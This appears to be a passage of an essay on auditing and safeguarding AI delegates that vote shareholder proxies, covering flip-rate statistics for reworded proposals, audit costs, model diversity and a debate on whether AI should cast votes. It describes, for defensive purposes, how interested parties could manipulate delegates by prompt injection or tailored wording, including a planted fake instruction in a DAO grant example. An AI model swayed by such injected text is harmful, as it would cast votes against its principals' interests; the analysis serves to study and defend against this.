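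If 14 of 200 recommendations flip, the rate is 7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 11 percent. The rate measures how sensitive the delegate is to this kind of rewording on this kind of proposal. It doesn't mean that an interested party could change 7 percent of the delegate's votes.

The auditor should also run each original a second time, since some recommendations may change without any rewording. If five do, rewording probably accounts for only about nine of the 14 flips. The direction of the flips also matters, because if 12 of the 14 moved toward supporting the proposal, activists could learn from the new wording how to phrase proposals to gain support.

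A low average can hide a serious weakness. When the principal's policy clearly settles a vote, the delegate will give the same answer however anyone words the proposal. Flips are more likely when the arguments are nearly balanced, and those are often the proposals that divide shareholders too. Suppose 20 of the 200 proposals had close votes, and 10 of the 14 flips were among them:

| Type of vote | Proposals | Flips | Flip rate |
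|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Not close | 180 | 4 | 2% |
| All | 200 | 14 | 7% |

An operator could truthfully advertise that its advice was stable 93 percent of the time, even if the advice stayed the same only about half the time on close votes, the ones an interested party would most want to change. With only 20 close votes in the sample, the true rate of stable advice on such votes could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. An auditor should include more close votes than a random sample would contain and report their results separately.

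The audit also tries only one rewording of each proposal, while an interested party can try hundreds and use the one that works best. Even if none of the 200 recommendations flipped, the true flip rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent, and a rare phrase that reliably misleads the delegate could easily be missing from the sample.

The computing is cheap compared with the human labor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models process) and $40 per million output tokens. Running each original twice and each new version once makes 600 runs. If each run reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000, the total is about $120. Writing and checking the new versions might take a person 20 minutes per proposal, or 67 hours in total. A model could do most of that work, but the operator would then have to trust the model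 not to change the request.

### Openness and variety

Publishing a delegate's policy helps both auditors and attackers find its weaknesses. Keeping the policy secret gives limited protection, because a company with its own account can still work out much of it. Secrecy also leaves ordinary principals knowing less about the policy than a determined company does.

An operator can publish the values and voting rules in advance, so that principals can decide whether to accept them, and hold back the exact filter settings and the proposals used in audits. Principals need those details less, and they would help an attacker more. The operator could give them to an independent auditor and publish them after the voting season. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full instructions beforehand. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so it would later show that the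 operator had released the real instructions.

Relying on only a few models creates a similar problem. Hall imagines three AI systems controlling 80 percent of proxy votes, which would let companies and activists concentrate on finding wording that sways those three. He recommends that AI companies offer models with a range of political outlooks. If shareholders used many different models, a text that misled one would often fail to mislead the others.

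But Gray Swan chose attacks for its benchmark that worked across several models, so some texts would mislead many of them at once. Using a variety of models can also mean including weaker ones. Suppose a delegate takes the majority view of three models, and an attack has a 1 percent chance of fooling the best model and a 30 percent chance of fooling each of the other two. If their failures are independent, the attack fools the majority about 9 percent of the time, so the delegate would be safer using the best model alone. If the two weaker models always fail together, the figure rises to 30 percent.

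Other models are more useful for flagging possible manipulation. The strongest model can make the recommendation, and if the others disagree, the delegate can send the vote to its principal. An attacker would then have to manipulate all three models to avoid this review. This also causes more false alarms, since models sometimes disagree when no one has manipulated them.

Each added model also needs inspecting, and some companies make this easier than others. In a comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use, including results for repeated attempts. OpenAI had published one score for one kind of use, and Google none for Gemini. OpenAI has since reported results for repeated attempts on GPT-6 Astra. A small pension fund could reasonably decide that one well-documented model is safer than five it can't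 assess, even though the market as a whole would be safer if funds chose different models from one another.

### Whether agents should cast votes

All of these safeguards leave some risk, so people disagree about whether an AI delegate should ever cast a vote or only advise.

Lavi makes the most ambitious case for letting AI delegates cast votes. Lavi argues that direct democracy fails in large societies because nobody has time to read and judge every law, and that a personal delegate could do this instead. Lavi compares using a delegate to hiring a lawyer, who brings expertise and processes technical material but works for the client. The proposal assumes that developers will first have solved problems such as errors and bias, so it supports building toward such a system rather than letting today's models vote.

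Lavi concedes that even then, campaigns could manipulate the public, and people who bear no responsibility for the results may hold careless opinions. Lavi would keep constitutional limits and use separate procedures for different kinds of legislation. The hardest remaining problem is that building the system requires a central authority, which would then have to give up control. Lavi offers no solution except a version of Pascal's wager, which is that the idea has a slight chance of being adopted if people develop it and none if they don't.

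On privacy, Lavi argues that armies and banks secure their systems and that many people no longer mind sharing their political views. This leaves out one purpose of a secret ballot, which is to stop others from buying or punishing votes. Ballot secrecy also conflicts with the safeguards above, because the detailed records that let a shareholder investigate a suspicious vote could, in a public election, show an employer or a government how someone voted.

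Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, oppose giving AI a role in formal democratic decisions. They grant that elected politicians often represent people badly and that AI agents might do better, and they call the experiment worth running. But they think accurate representation would not be enough. Citizens develop civic virtue by taking part in politics, which they can't do through an agent. Citizens also change their minds by meeting people who disagree with them. A delegate that learns its principal's preferences from a survey keeps applying them after the principal's views change. Asking the principal again would fix only part of this, because the principal still wouldn't have had to face the other side.

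Lazar and Manuali doubt that the agents would be as varied in their thinking as the people they represent, which might weaken the advantage of having many voters. Political argument also brings out information and new ideas that adding up existing opinions would miss. They accept that agents might reproduce some of this in a virtual political arena, which would have to be built first.

Their remaining objection is closest to the problem of capture. People who lose a vote need a reason to accept the result, so the procedure has to be simple, secure and open to challenge. Nobody can guarantee that a language model's decision was free of outside influence. When the stakes are high, people have an incentive to influence it, including by prompt injection. This argument is strongest against a single model that decides what a whole group wants. If every citizen has a separate delegate and officials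 count the votes as usual, the count remains easy to understand. The losers could still doubt that the votes reflected what citizens wanted, particularly if most delegates ran on the same few models.

The objections about civic virtue and changing one's mind are much weaker for shareholder voting, because few people buy an index fund to take part in public life, and the fund's manager already votes for them. But the concern about hidden influence applies just as much.

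Lazar and Manuali do see a place for AI outside formal decisions, where it could help people find, understand, translate or simplify information. They warn that summaries can change the meaning of a text or leave out a minority's objections, so even this role needs careful testing.

Hall's view falls between the two positions. He likes the idea of AI delegates, but he fooled his own in about ten minutes. He recommends treating AI as one advisor among many and says he won't let his delegate vote unsupervised again soon. Injection scores have improved since he wrote, which weakens the part of his argument that relies on hidden commands, but not the part that relies on false claims in ordinary language. His advice also works only if the advisors are independent of each other. A chatbot, a proxy advisor that uses the same model and a news summary written by that model could all repeat the same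 mistake.

Hall's approach seems right for a large investor's contested votes, where mistakes matter most and staff have time to look. The choice is harder for a small shareholder who won't read anything, because the alternative to an automatic vote is usually no vote. A delegate that follows the shareholder's values most of the time would be better than not voting, provided its errors don't all favor the party that tries hardest to influence it.

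A mixed system could cast routine votes automatically and hold contested ones for approval, but it would need a rule for principals who don't respond before the deadline. If it votes anyway, the approval step protects only the people who answer. If it abstains, an interested party can benefit by causing votes to be held. An opponent of a DAO grant, for instance, could post an obvious fake instruction in the grant's favor, and every delegate that detected the attack and got no reply would withhold a vote the grant might have won on its merits. A better rule would be to remove the suspicious text, decide again without it and tell the principal what happened.
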